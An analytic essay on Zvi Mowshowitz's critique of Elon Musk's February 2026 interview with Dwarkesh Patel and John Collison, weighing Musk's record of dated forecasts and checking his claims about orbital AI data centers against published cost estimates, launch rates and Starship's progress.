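# Zvi Mowshowitz's critique of Elon Musk's February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison

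## The interview, the commentary, and how far Mowshowitz trusts Musk's word

On 5 February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the businessman John Collison published a long interview with Elon Musk, much of it about Musk's plan to run AI from orbit. Twelve days later the writer Zvi Mowshowitz published a reply that goes through the interview point by point and rejects a good deal of it. It covers rockets, electricity, chip factories, robots, China and the US federal budget. Mowshowitz worries most about whether Musk has any workable idea of how to make very powerful AI safe.

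Musk runs the rocket company SpaceX and the car maker Tesla, and he founded xAI, the AI company behind the Grok models. Patel is known for long, heavily prepared interviews, many with AI researchers. Collison, cofounder and president of the payments company Stripe, also released the conversation on his own podcast, Cheeky Pint. Mowshowitz, a former trader and professional *Magic: The Gathering* player, writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, which covers AI closely. Most of his replies to Musk reflect his view that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work, would probably kill everyone if companies built it on their present course.

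The timing of the February interview matters for how to read Musk, because he was describing a business in which he would soon be selling shares. Three days before the interview came out, SpaceX announced that it was buying xAI. Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, noted that the deal came ahead of an expected sale of SpaceX shares to the public. The price put SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to people familiar with the terms cited in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). The share sale followed in June. It raised a record $75 billion, and the stock rose 19% on its first day, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX value surges past $2 trillion in historic IPO debut* (2026).

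The episode runs for 2 hours and 49 minutes, and the transcript, which Patel published as *Elon Musk*, divides it into eight parts. The first (37 minutes) covers orbital data centers, which are satellites that carry AI chips, run on their own solar panels and shed heat through radiators. The second (23 minutes) covers Grok and alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend, or aims that are good for people. The next three cover xAI's business plan (17 minutes), Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus and how to manufacture it (13 minutes), and whether China wins by default (14 minutes). The sixth (36 minutes) covers lessons from running SpaceX, and the seventh (18 minutes) covers DOGE, the federal cost-cutting effort that Musk led in 2025. The last (about ten minutes) covers the TeraFab, a chip factory that Musk wants to build on a larger scale than any existing plant.

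### How the commentary works

Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* uses a format that he keeps for podcasts. He lists the main things Musk said and nests his own replies underneath. Quotation marks mean exact words, and everything else is paraphrase. He warns that he leaves out some points. One is the story of how SpaceX switched its Starship rocket from carbon fiber to steel, which fills a good part of the management discussion but which he skips as hard to excerpt. For the alignment part, he drops the list and quotes at length because he could hardly believe some of what he had heard. A postscript moves on from the interview to the departure of safety staff from xAI, Musk's public answer to Mowshowitz on the subject, and Musk's attacks on Amanda Askell, who shapes the character of Anthropic's Claude models.

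Mowshowitz's paraphrases need checking against the transcript. For example, he reports that Musk thinks he might be living in a simulation because SpaceX keeps finding ways to earn money from its rockets, and objects that this does not follow. In the transcript, Patel brought up the revenue. Musk gave a different argument, though still a poor one, about how unlikely his whole situation seemed to him, with rockets, chips, robots and solar power in space all arriving together.

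Mowshowitz opens with nine takeaways. He finds Musk "more confused than ever about alignment". He describes a business plan built on orbital data centers, robots, in-house chip factories and virtual workers, which Musk expects to turn into an "infinite money glitch". Musk believes China will win otherwise, and he seems content with a future in which humans may not survive so long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. To Mowshowitz, safety at xAI looks "quite bad". He writes that Musk has "interesting views" on working with evil governments, often makes false statements on purpose, and has lately been on "megatilt", a play on "tilt", the poker term for losing control of one's temper. He ends the list by granting that Musk "has given us many great things". Several of the items reflect his complaint that Musk keeps describing a singularity, a period in which AI improves itself and the economy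 so fast that ordinary forecasts stop working, and then goes back to talking about revenue.

The most serious charge in the takeaways is deliberate falsehood, but Mowshowitz is less sure of it later in the post. In discussing DOGE, he writes that he cannot tell how much of what Musk says comes from ignorance, how much from the people around him, and how much from malice. He probably means different statements in the two places, but a reader who stops at the takeaways will still get a firmer verdict on Musk's honesty than the body of the post supports.

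Readers on Substack mostly took Mowshowitz's side. One commenter defended him against the charge of harshness, called Musk "deeply unimpressive in this interview", and thought that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had handled Patel's hard questions much better. Another dismissed data centers in space because they would be hard to cool, and someone replied that this sounded right but that they had not run the numbers. The liveliest thread was about the mass driver, a launcher that Musk wants to build on the Moon to throw satellites into deep space. One reader saw it as a weapon and a bid for sole control of civilization. Another answered that the world's defense ministries would never allow it to run without safeguards. Mowshowitz had asked Claude about the device and reported its answer, that it would probably achieve little militarily. On the forum LessWrong, where the post also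 appeared, a commenter looked into that question and somewhat disagreed. These commenters already follow Mowshowitz, so their reactions are weak evidence about whose arguments were better.

### Bounded distrust

Before responding to Musk's claims, Mowshowitz explains how he treats Musk as a source. He calls Musk an unreliable narrator who will say things that a minute's checking would show to be false. He discusses this as a problem of bounded distrust, which means working out which kinds of statement from an unreliable source you can still trust, and how far.

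The phrase "bounded distrust" comes from Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*. In *Bounded Distrust* (2022), Alexander imagines a liberal who distrusts Fox News but sees it report, with live footage, a mass shooting at Yankee Stadium. The liberal rightly believes the report, because although Fox slants its coverage, making up a shooting would cause a giant scandal and might force the channel to close. Biased sources freely mislead in some ways but not in others, and people who know the difference can still learn from them. With practice, they can also work out what a misleading statement implies. In Alexander's example, Soviet citizens who heard the government announce a "good" harvest rather than a "glorious" one understood that they were going to starve.

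Mowshowitz wrote a long response to the essay that same year. He accepted the central idea but doubted that it still worked as well as Alexander thought, because breaking the old rules now had milder consequences and so people mostly no longer followed them. He added that a source may be willing to sacrifice all its credibility for a single lie if enough depends on it, so a record of honesty gives the listener the least protection when the stakes are highest.

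Mowshowitz's one firm rule for Musk's statements is that a timeline from him "means nothing". Other types of statement "can be trusted to varying degrees". Mowshowitz adds that Musk gets many very important things right, and that some of his false beliefs have helped him build companies.

This gives the reader little guidance. Alexander's method depends on penalties, and Mowshowitz complains that they do not seem to affect Musk, who has defied the SEC, the US securities regulator, and gone on running his companies. If nothing restrains Musk, it is hard to see where distrust of him should stop. Mowshowitz never says which of Musk's statements he would accept, but he does accept some. He takes at face value Musk's view that humans will not control something vastly more intelligent than themselves, which is an awkward thing for someone building AI to say. He also does not dispute Musk's report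 that the chipmakers TSMC and Samsung are already building factories as fast as they can, which outsiders can check.

When Collison asked why SpaceX might go public, Musk became guarded. He said that careless talk about companies that might sell shares had consequences, and that it could delay the offering. Mowshowitz credits him with "admirable restraint". So Musk does watch what he says when a regulator enforces limits on it. But moments earlier he had said that, if his predictions came true, SpaceX would launch more AI than existed in total on Earth. He was careful about finance but not at all careful about forecasts, which is roughly the distinction Mowshowitz's rule implies.

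### Musk's dated forecasts

Mowshowitz gives no list of failed forecasts in support of the rule, presumably because his readers can supply their own. Three have clear outcomes.

- **Self-driving.** In April 2019, at an event for Tesla investors, Musk said that the company would have over a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla had none at the end of 2020. It began carrying paying passengers in June 2025, in Austin, with a small number of cars and an employee in each front passenger seat.
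- **Starship.** In September 2019 Musk said that he wanted the rocket to reach orbit in less than six months. The first launch of the full vehicle came in April 2023, almost 43 months later, and ended in an explosion about four minutes after liftoff.
- **Mars.** In September 2017 he showed a plan to land at least two cargo ships on Mars in 2022 and to send people in 2024, and he called the first date aspirational. No SpaceX ship left for Mars in either year.

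These cases are famous because Musk missed. A fair test would count the hits among all the dated forecasts he made in a fixed period, and there would be some. In 2014 Tesla planned to build 500,000 cars a year by 2020. Musk later moved the date up to 2018 and missed it badly, but Tesla built about 510,000 cars in 2020, as first planned. Musk has also erred toward pessimism. On the day SpaceX shares began trading, he said that he had once given the company "less than a 10% chance", as Popa reports in *SpaceX rings the bell on its record Nasdaq debut* (2026). A founder risks nothing by saying that on such a day, but it fits a pattern in which Musk is much worse at judging when something will happen than whether it will.

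Musk told Patel and Collison that he tries to set deadlines "at the 50th percentile", the most aggressive date he thinks his teams have an even chance of meeting, so he expects to be late half the time. He said he does this because work expands to fill the schedule, and a team given five years will take five years. Since these deadlines are meant to make people hurry, they may be a poor guide to when Musk privately expects the work to be done.

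Honest even-odds deadlines could partly explain a record like Musk's. If a product needs three teams, each with an independent, even chance of finishing on time, the product has a one in eight chance (½ × ½ × ½) of arriving on time. Musk's largest projects also depend on several efforts at once, and he says himself that AI in orbit needs launch capacity, solar power and chips to grow in step. But the arithmetic doesn't explain the size of the misses. A six-month estimate that turned into 43 months, and then ended in an explosion, was probably not near the 50th percentile to begin with. Musk also said "mark my words" when he claimed that space will be the cheapest place for AI within 36 months, so he wasn't presenting that deadline as an even bet.

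Mowshowitz treats the 50% remark as a question of management and does not connect it with his rule about timelines. He objects that nobody should set such deadlines unless they are prepared to miss them. He then writes that the strategy "seems almost optimized to get us all killed in an AI context", but gives no argument for this, though one is easy to supply. A company racing toward a date it has an even chance of missing will be tempted to cut work that nobody would miss immediately, and safety testing is an obvious candidate.

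Taken literally, "means nothing" would imply that Musk is just as likely to announce a date when it is impossible as when it is feasible, so hearing the date should not change a listener's estimate. The car factory suggests that this goes a little too far. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that Musk's delays vary too much for listeners to correct for them. If he were always late by the same factor, they could adjust his dates, as Alexander's Soviet citizens did with the harvest. But his factor has been about one for the cars and at least seven for Starship, and nobody yet knows what it will be for Mars.

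Even the strict version of the rule gives no grounds for believing the opposite of what Musk says. Mowshowitz answers the 36-month forecast with a flat "No", then cites a figure of 19% from Manifold, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The price can be read as the crowd's estimate of the event's probability. A flat "No" implies a probability well below 19%, and the rule can't justify the lower number, because a worthless forecast leaves the question open. Mowshowitz needs facts about rockets and costs to justify it.

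The same goes for Musk's reasons. He argues that a solar panel yields about five times as much power in space as on the ground, since space has no night, clouds or atmosphere. An engineer can check that claim without holding any opinion of Musk. Mowshowitz replies that someone still has to put all the hardware in space. His objection is about cost and doesn't depend on Musk's record of missed deadlines.

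## Whether space will be the cheapest place for AI within 36 months

Musk based his forecast about space on a shortage of electricity. He told Patel and Collison that chip output is growing almost exponentially while electricity output is close to flat everywhere except China, so the world will soon have chips it cannot turn on. He argued that each way of getting more power on the ground is slow. A utility takes a year just to study a request for a large connection. A company can build its own gas plant, as xAI did for its Colossus 2 data center, but permit problems in Tennessee forced xAI to build across the border in Mississippi and run power lines back. Gas turbines are sold out through 2030, according to Musk, because only three companies cast their blades and vanes. Imported solar panels face US tariffs of several hundred percent, and he called American solar production "pitiful".

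Musk argued that orbit avoids all of this. He said a solar panel there yields five times as much power and needs no batteries, because there is no night. It also needs less glass and heavy framing, because there is no weather. Musk first said that solar power in space would be five times cheaper than on Earth, then raised that to ten because of the batteries. He concluded that once launch becomes cheap, space will be "by far the cheapest place to put AI", and predicted this would happen in 30 to 36 months. The interview came out in February 2026, so he was predicting a date between August 2028 and February 2029.

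Musk conflates the claim that power on the ground will run short with the claim that orbit will cost less. A shortage could drive companies into orbit even if orbit cost more. It would make orbit the cheapest place only if power on the ground became so scarce that getting it cost more than launching a data center.

### Patel's objection and Mowshowitz's replies

Patel had opened the interview by saying that energy makes up only 10–15% of a data center's lifetime cost, and that most of the rest goes on GPUs, the chips that run AI, which nobody can service in orbit. On those figures, free electricity would save at most 15%, so orbit would be cheaper only if its added costs were smaller than that saving. Musk did not dispute the share but answered that "the availability of energy is the issue", which changes the subject from cost to supply.

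Later figures support Patel on power's share of the cost. *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), a study for the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the full cost of one current Nvidia GPU in a ground data center at $2.37 an hour. Operating costs, mostly for power, account for 21 cents of that, or about 9%.

Patel also asked how anyone would service GPUs that fail, as they often do during training. Musk replied that most failures come early in a chip's life, so SpaceX can run the chips on the ground first, discard those that fail and launch the rest, which he called "quite reliable". Patel then asked why problems that nobody has had to solve before, such as linking satellites by laser and protecting chips from radiation, would be easier than making more turbines. Musk told him to try making more turbines and see. Musk has tried to power a gigawatt of chips on the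 ground, so his frustration is some evidence of how hard it is to make more turbines, but not of how hard the satellite problems would be.

Mowshowitz doesn't address the 10–15% objection or the question of repairs, although they are the best points anyone raises in this part of the interview. He simply answers "No" to the deadline and points out that someone has to launch all the hardware. His only other argument is that flat electricity output is "a policy choice" and that the country builds little because of both regulation and economics.

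Mowshowitz is careless with some details. Musk said that SpaceX and Tesla would probably have to make turbine blades and vanes, but Mowshowitz writes that Musk would make the turbines. He also compares Musk's terawatts with all American energy use, whereas Musk had compared them with American electricity, a much smaller quantity.

A larger gap is that Mowshowitz does not calculate the costs. The 19% from Manifold does not help much, because he does not explain what the market would count as a yes. A bet on whether SpaceX will have some AI chips running in orbit by early 2029 should trade far higher than a bet on whether orbit will be the cheapest place to run them.

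### Whether power on the ground is running out

Nishball and colleagues found much to support Musk's view of the grid. In northern Virginia, the largest data-center market, a new grid connection takes about seven years in practice. Spare capacity across the regional US grids fell from 70 gigawatts in 2021 to 18 in 2025, and they expect a shortfall of about 40 gigawatts by 2030 on present plans. The main turbine makers have little left to sell for this decade.

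Nishball and colleagues disagree with Musk about what builders will do next. They compare the situation to the "peak oil" fears of the 1970s, when people expected oil to run out, but the price rose until harder sources became worth drilling. A grid-connected data center costs $12–15 million per megawatt to build. Converting a cryptocurrency mine that already has a grid connection costs about the same, but these sites will supply only about 8 gigawatts by 2028. A data center with its own generators costs $15–20 million per megawatt, and paying for new factories to make the turbines and transformers raises that to more than $20 million. Each megawatt of AI capacity earns roughly $12–13 million a year, so a builder can afford to spend a few million more per megawatt to avoid a seven-year wait. Nishball and colleagues expect data centers with their own generation to grow from under 7% of new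 capacity in 2025 to half by 2028.

Mowshowitz is therefore more right about economics than about policy. US electricity output stayed flat for years mainly because demand did, and supply is responding now that a buyer will pay almost anything. But calling flat output a choice makes it sound quicker to reverse than it is. No policy change could have led to more turbine blades by 2027, and a seven-year queue is longer than the 36 months in Musk's forecast.

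As part of the same argument, Musk guessed that toward the end of 2026, operators of large clusters would be unable to turn their chips on, and the chips would be "piling up". This was a reasonable guess, since Microsoft's Nadella had said in late 2025 that he might have chips sitting in inventory for lack of powered buildings to plug them into. By June 2026, however, Nishball and colleagues described the opposite problem. They wrote that data centers had more space and power than the available chips could use, and that the shortage had moved to TSMC's most advanced production lines and to the memory that AI chips need. They projected tens of gigawatts of spare data-center capacity over the next few years.

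The December forecast looks wrong for the industry as a whole, though it is only June and some companies surely do have chips waiting for a building. According to Tom's Hardware, SpaceX itself told investors in its share-sale filing that AI in orbit at scale would take "significantly more" chips than it can currently get. That weakens the near-term case for orbit, because moving AI to space would not fix a chip shortage.

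### What a gigawatt costs on the ground and in orbit

Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), published three months after Mowshowitz's reply, provides the calculation his reply lacked. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, modeled the cost of one gigawatt of computing over five years in six scenarios, three on the ground and three in orbit. It assumed the same $25.6 billion of computer hardware in every scenario, nearly all of it chips and the servers around them.

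| Scenario | Cost over five years | Share spent on computer hardware | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground, grid connection | $37.6 billion | 68% | $12.0 billion |
| Ground, own solar and batteries | $42.5 billion | 60% | $16.9 billion |
| Ground, own solar with gas backup | $36.8 billion | 70% | $11.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kilogram | $48.2 billion | 53% | $22.6 billion |
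| Orbit, launch at $100 per kilogram | $35.0 billion | 73% | $9.4 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $50 per kilogram | $30.3 billion | 84% | $4.7 billion |

Orbit can save money only in the last column. That column is larger than Patel's 10–15% because a satellite also needs no building, land, staff or cooling plant, so his objection understates what orbit might save. But even in the cheapest scenario, the total cost is only 19% lower than on the grid. Musk expected space to become "ridiculously better" soon after it became the cheapest option, and a 19% saving is far short of that.

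None of the six scenarios uses the price of launch at the time, which Forethought put at about $1,500 per kilogram. In the $250 scenario, the radiators shed about 175 watts per kilogram of radiator and make up 13% of the satellites' mass, so a gigawatt of satellites weighs about 44,000 tonnes. Launching that much at the price at the time would cost $66 billion, over five times what a grid-connected operator spends on everything except computers, so Mowshowitz's one-line objection is correct at that price.

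Cheaper launch alone would not quite make orbit as cheap as the grid. Cutting the launch price from $250 to $100 takes roughly $9 billion off the first orbital scenario, including replacement satellites, and leaves it at about $39 billion. Forethought gets down to $35 billion by also assuming that engineers make the equipment 17% lighter than on Earth and run the radiators warmer. The $50 scenario assumes equipment 54% lighter than on Earth.

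Musk's factor of five for solar panels is about right. Sunlight delivers 1,361 watts per square meter above the atmosphere, against about 1,000 in full sun on the ground. Forethought assumes a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night and so keeps the satellite almost always in sunlight. It estimates that panels there produce power 95% of the time, compared with an equivalent of 28–32% at good sites on the ground. Multiplying the two ratios gives panels in orbit an advantage of 4 to 4.6 times.

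The cost advantage is smaller, partly because panels in space do not last. Forethought expects ordinary silicon cells to lose 8% of their output a year to radiation, so a satellite has to start with about one and a half times the panels it needs if it is to have enough in its fifth year. The satellite then burns up, while a panel on the ground that produces a fifth as much can work for 20 years or more, so the two produce roughly the same energy over their lifetimes.

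Forethought also priced the power supply separately. To provide one kilowatt around the clock, a satellite needs about $1,200 of solar hardware weighing 17.6 kilograms. At a launch price of $250 per kilogram, the total is about $5,600, almost exactly the price of a ground plant that combines solar panels, some batteries and a gas turbine for bad weather. At $1,500 per kilogram, the total is more than $27,000. Musk's point about batteries matters if the ground plant has no gas backup. Such a plant costs about $20,300 per kilowatt, $14,000 of it for batteries, and orbit would be cheaper once launch fell below about $1,100 per kilogram. But most builders in a hurry will buy the turbine if they can get one. The comparison also favors orbit because it charges the whole price of the ground plant to its first five years.

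### Cooling, repairs and bandwidth

Cooling probably doesn't rule out the idea, though the Substack reader who dismissed it on those grounds had a reasonable concern. With no air to carry heat away, a satellite has to radiate it as infrared light. The power a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature above absolute zero, so running a radiator slightly warmer helps a lot. A flat white panel radiating from both sides sheds 633 watts per square meter at 20°C and 866 at 40°C, after subtracting the heat it absorbs from the Sun and the Earth. At 20°C, a megawatt of computing needs about 1,600 square meters of panel.

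Whether that is a problem depends on the panel's weight. Nishball and colleagues call cooling the largest structural constraint on computing in orbit, and note that the International Space Station's radiators can remove only 70 kilowatts, half of what a single rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs gives off. Those radiators, a 1990s design, remove about 13 watts per kilogram. Forethought thinks carbon-fiber panels could remove 175 to 360, which would cut cooling to 2–5% of the total cost, less than operators spend on it on Earth. Nobody has flown such panels at close to the necessary size. If engineers could not improve on the old design at all, Forethought estimates that cooling would add about $3.5 billion per gigawatt at a launch price of $100 per kilogram, enough to make orbit more expensive than the grid again.

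Musk's answer to Patel about repairs covers only part of the problem. Running the chips on the ground first catches early failures, and Nishball and colleagues include about $10,500 for this in the cost of a 16-GPU satellite. But they also report that 3–6% of the GPUs in a ground cluster need human attention each year, so they allow for 20% spare chips in orbit, where nobody can service them. Based on Meta's experience with a cluster of 16,384 GPUs, Forethought assumes that 9% fail each year. At that rate, a satellite would lose 38% of its computing power in five years but still carry the solar panels and radiators for the failed chips. Forethought adds 38% to the cost of launch and all non-chip hardware to cover this. That seems too much, since a satellite losing 9% a year still averages about 80% of its original capacity over the five years. However, chips could fail more often in orbit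 than on Earth, and nobody has run enough of them there to know.

Radiation might be one reason for a higher rate, but the early tests are encouraging. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Project Suncatcher, a plan for clusters of satellites carrying the company's own AI chips. The researchers put one of the chips in a proton beam. Its memory began to malfunction at nearly three times the dose it would receive in five years behind shielding, and the chip suffered no permanent failure from accumulated radiation at 20 times that dose. Particles also flip bits and silently corrupt results. The researchers estimate that this happens about once in every three million inferences (single runs of a finished model, such as answering a question). They consider that rate probably acceptable for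 inference but do not yet know how it would affect training, where an error can spread through the model.

Bandwidth is a worse problem for training in orbit. The GPUs that train a large model constantly exchange data at hundreds of gigabits per second per chip, while commercial laser links between satellites carry between 1 and 100 gigabits per second in total. Google proposes flying the satellites very close together, because received power falls with the square of the distance. The Suncatcher paper describes a cluster of 81 satellites inside a circle one kilometer in radius, with neighbors 100 to 200 meters apart. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that links in such a cluster could carry about 10 terabits per second, and they have sent 800 gigabits per second each way across a laboratory bench.

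Musk told Patel that most AI work will be inference, which satellites can do without much contact with each other, so his plan can work within this limit for a while. But his claim was about AI in general. If orbit is cheap for inference but hopeless for training large models, the claim is true only of inference.

### Why the estimates disagree

Nishball and colleagues expect orbit to become competitive much later than Forethought does. They priced a small satellite with 16 GPUs, launched in 2026 with current technology. After allowing for spare chips and downtime, each GPU costs $10.91 an hour in orbit and $2.49 on the ground, a more than fourfold difference. Even with big improvements in radiators, solar arrays and reliability, their main scenario has orbit still around 30% more expensive in the early 2030s and matching the cost on the ground in about 2040.

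SemiAnalysis also modeled an "Elon Musk case", in which new data-center capacity on the ground peaks in 2028 and then stays low for decades, while Musk's own chip factory succeeds. Even on these assumptions, the costs of data centers in space and on the ground only come close to each other by the early 2030s, a few years later than Musk predicted.

Much of the disagreement comes from the price of the satellite itself. In the SemiAnalysis estimate, everything except the computers costs about $3.1 million, of which launch is $1.6 million. Even if SpaceX launched it for free, the remaining $1.5 million would be four times the $382,000 that an equivalent share of a ground data center costs. That remainder is about $49,000 per kilowatt, while Forethought's $250 scenario leaves only about $5,000 per kilowatt after launch and replacements. Both could be right, because SemiAnalysis is pricing something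 close to a prototype and Forethought a mass-produced satellite with cheap commercial solar cells. SpaceX knows how to build satellites by the thousand, but these would be of a new kind, and their cost would have to fall roughly ninefold to reach Forethought's figure. Neither Musk nor Mowshowitz mentions this. Mowshowitz's objection is about putting the hardware in space, but making it may cost just as much.

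The Suncatcher paper is less favorable to orbit than it may seem, because Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compared only the cost of launch with the cost of electricity. They left out the price of the satellite, and they warn that the paper is not a full economic analysis. At $200 per kilogram, launching a satellite like those in SpaceX's Starlink internet network would cost about $810 a year for each kilowatt it supplies, spread over the satellite's life. That is within the range of $570 to $3,000 a year that American data centers pay for a kilowatt of power. In the paper's main projection, launch prices reach $200 per kilogram in about 2035, provided they keep falling by 20% each time the total mass SpaceX has launched doubles. That would take around 180 Starship launches a year.

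*Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) reached the least encouraging result. It calculates how much an operator could spend on an orbital data center without exceeding the cost of one on the ground. Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, estimates that an orbital data center weighs 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt, consistent with the 44 implied by Forethought's figures. On the ground, the infrastructure for a kilowatt of computing costs $10,000 to $40,000. To match that at 40 kilograms per kilowatt, an operator could spend $250 to $1,000 per kilogram on building and launching the satellite combined, before paying for communications or for replacing the satellite when it wears out.

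The top of that range is well above Forethought's $100. But grid-connected data centers cost $12–15 million per megawatt according to Nishball and colleagues, which allows only $300 to $375 per kilogram, and building their prototype satellite would alone cost several times that. Turyshev concludes that general computing for users on Earth is viable only if the satellites are cheap, long-lived and almost always busy, and send little data to the ground. He thinks the credible early uses are processing images and other data that satellites have already collected in orbit, and adding some computing to communications networks. *Deep Tech to Space* (2026), a study of satellite data centers, likewise judges them technically feasible today but not yet competitive on cost.

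### Starship's progress by the end of 2026

All of the optimistic numbers depend on SpaceX reusing both stages of Starship many times. Forethought assumed that a complete rocket costs $90 million to build. On that assumption, a launch costs about $475 per kilogram if SpaceX throws the whole rocket away. Reusing the booster ten times lowers that only to $228, because each flight still destroys a $30 million upper stage. Reusing both stages ten times lowers it to $93, and 25 times to $51. Running AI in orbit therefore costs about the same as running it on the ground if each upper stage flies about ten times.

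SpaceX caught an upper stage for the first time on 14 November 2026, after Forethought had published those figures. SpacePolicyOnline's *SpaceX Catches a Starship* (2026) reports that the arms of the launch tower in Texas caught the stage after it had spent 22 hours in space and completed 14 orbits. It was only the second Starship to reach orbit, and it had released 26 new Starlink satellites. SpaceX had also hoped to catch the booster, but it diverted and came down in the Gulf of Mexico.

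After catching a rocket, SpaceX still has to prepare it to fly again. The company has twice flown used boosters but has not shown that it can turn either stage around quickly (Wall 2026, *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight 15 chopsticks catch?*). Engineers still have to assess the heat shield and engines of the stage they caught (Greenwood 2026, *What Elon Musk's SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions*). If the shield needs long repairs after each flight, the cost per kilogram will stay well above Forethought's figures, which allow only about $5 million a flight for operations and refurbishment.

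SpaceX's history suggests how long the rest may take. It first landed a Falcon 9 booster in December 2015, first reflew one in March 2017, and first flew one for a tenth time in May 2021, almost five and a half years after the first landing. Musk's deadline leaves Starship 27 months from its first catch. SpaceX has learned a lot since 2015 and may well go faster, but an upper stage comes back from orbit at several times a booster's speed and takes far more heat.

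Meanwhile, launch prices have hardly changed. Nishball and colleagues put Falcon 9 at $1,400 to $1,800 per kilogram in June. Turyshev's comparison, based on the public price of hiring a whole Falcon 9, implies about $3,400. For Starship, Nishball and colleagues report that SpaceX envisions about $250 per kilogram at some future date. At that price, Forethought estimates that orbit would cost 28% more than the grid.

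The merger with xAI helps Musk here, however, because SpaceX can launch its own satellites at cost instead of at the price it charges customers. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that using each Starship ten times could bring that cost down to $60 per kilogram, while SpaceX, with few competitors, might still charge customers nearly $250. Orbit could then become the cheapest place for SpaceX to run AI years before it made sense for Google or anyone else who has to buy launches.

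SpaceX was more cautious in its share-sale filing than Musk was in public. At Davos in January 2026, he called AI in space a "no-brainer" that was two to three years away. The Next Web's *SpaceX's IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work* compares this remark with the filing, which says that the plans for computing in orbit use unproven technologies and "may not achieve commercial viability". The warning is limited evidence that SpaceX doubts the plans, because US law requires companies to list their risks and doing so also protects them if investors later sue, as The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) explains. In the same filing, SpaceX told investors that it expects computing in space to improve the economics of AI. But the warning does show that the company would not endorse Musk's certainty in a document for which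 it could be liable.

SpaceX is serious about trying. CBS News' *Would filling space with orbital data centers ruin the night sky?* (2026) reports that the US communications regulator has cleared it to launch a million data-center satellites. But according to Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer* (2026), it planned to launch the first of them, which will carry Nvidia hardware, only in late 2027. That leaves at most about 14 months to go from one satellite to the cheapest computing anywhere. Forethought, the most optimistic of the groups that estimated the full cost, expects orbit to become competitive three to five years after May 2026 if Starship stays on schedule. Even its earliest date is a few months after Musk's latest. A probability of a few percent seems about right for Musk's claim as he stated it, which makes Mowshowitz's "No" a better forecast than the 19% he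 quoted beside it.

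## Whether hundreds of gigawatts a year could be launched by 2031

Collison asked Musk how much AI there would be on Earth and in space by February 2031, five years after the interview. Musk predicted that SpaceX would by then be launching more AI every year than the total running on Earth. He expected that to mean at least "a few hundred gigawatts per year", and he thought rockets could carry about a terawatt a year before fuel became hard to supply.

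Patel put the world's AI computing at 20–25 gigawatts at the time of the interview. For one year's launches to exceed everything on the ground, the world's stock of AI chips would have to roughly double that year, with nearly all the new chips going to orbit. The doubling is believable, since the stock has been growing at about that pace, but it is much harder to believe that so few of the new chips would stay on Earth.

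Mowshowitz quotes the forecast but doesn't answer it, although Musk had supplied nearly all the numbers needed to check it. A few lines earlier, Mowshowitz writes that he would like to trust Musk on this subject but can't trust his judgment or trust him to say what he really thinks. That is a reason not to accept the forecast on Musk's word, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong.

### One launch every 53 minutes

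Musk said his satellites would supply 100 kilowatts per ton. At that ratio, 100 gigawatts of satellites would weigh a million tons. Launching them in a year, at 100 tons per launch, would take 10,000 launches, or one every 53 minutes. Patel did a similar calculation and asked Musk to describe a world with a Starship launch every hour. Musk replied that airlines fly more often than that, and Patel pointed out that there are a lot of airports.

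Musk thought 20 or 30 ships (Starship's upper stages) might be enough. A ship has to wait until its orbit brings it back over the launch site, so he supposed that each could fly about every 30 hours. Thirty ships on that schedule would make 8,760 flights a year, which is enough if each flight carries 114 tons.

Musk's arithmetic works only for 100 gigawatts. Mowshowitz obscures this by writing that Musk thinks he can "do it" with 20–30 Starships right after quoting the forecast of a few hundred gigawatts. Musk gave that number of ships for 10,000 launches and added that SpaceX would build more. On the same schedule, 300 gigawatts would take about 100 ships.

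Musk's least plausible number is 100 kilowatts per ton, which allows only 10 kilograms of satellite per kilowatt. The satellites in Forethought's $250 scenario weigh 44 kilograms per kilowatt, more than four times as much. Forethought also expects a fully reusable Starship to carry 150 tons, which would offset part of the extra weight. The table shows what 100 gigawatts a year would require under each assumption. For 300 gigawatts, the number of launches and ships triples.

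| Satellite weight | Payload per launch | Launches a year | Time between launches | Ships, each flying every 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg per kilowatt (Musk) | 100 tons | 10,000 | 53 minutes | 35 |
| 10 kg per kilowatt (Musk) | 150 tons | 6,700 | 79 minutes | 23 |
| 44 kg per kilowatt (Forethought) | 100 tons | 44,000 | 12 minutes | 151 |
| 44 kg per kilowatt (Forethought) | 150 tons | 29,300 | 18 minutes | 101 |

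The 30-hour schedule is also optimistic. The ship that SpaceX caught in November had flown for 22.5 hours, according to Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026). If ordinary flights took that long, crews would have 7.5 hours to inspect the ship, stack it on a booster, load it and fuel it. SpaceX has not yet flown any ship twice. Forethought notes that its record for turning around a Falcon 9 booster, which has an easier return, is nine days.

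SpaceX would also need more launch pads and a new permit. Ten thousand launches a year is 27 a day, so SpaceX would need about ten pads even if each could handle three launches a day. The Federal Aviation Administration's site approvals currently cap Starship at 145 launches a year, enough for about half a gigawatt by Forethought's estimate. Forethought thinks regulators probably won't block the build-out, because the current administration favors commercial space, but warns that raising the cap a hundredfold could provoke opposition.

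Musk's guess that fuel would be hard to supply at around a terawatt a year seems sound. A launch burns about 4,500 tons of propellant, a little over a fifth of it methane. At his ratio of launches to power, a terawatt a year would take 100,000 launches and about 100 million tons of methane, which is more than a tenth of annual US natural gas production.

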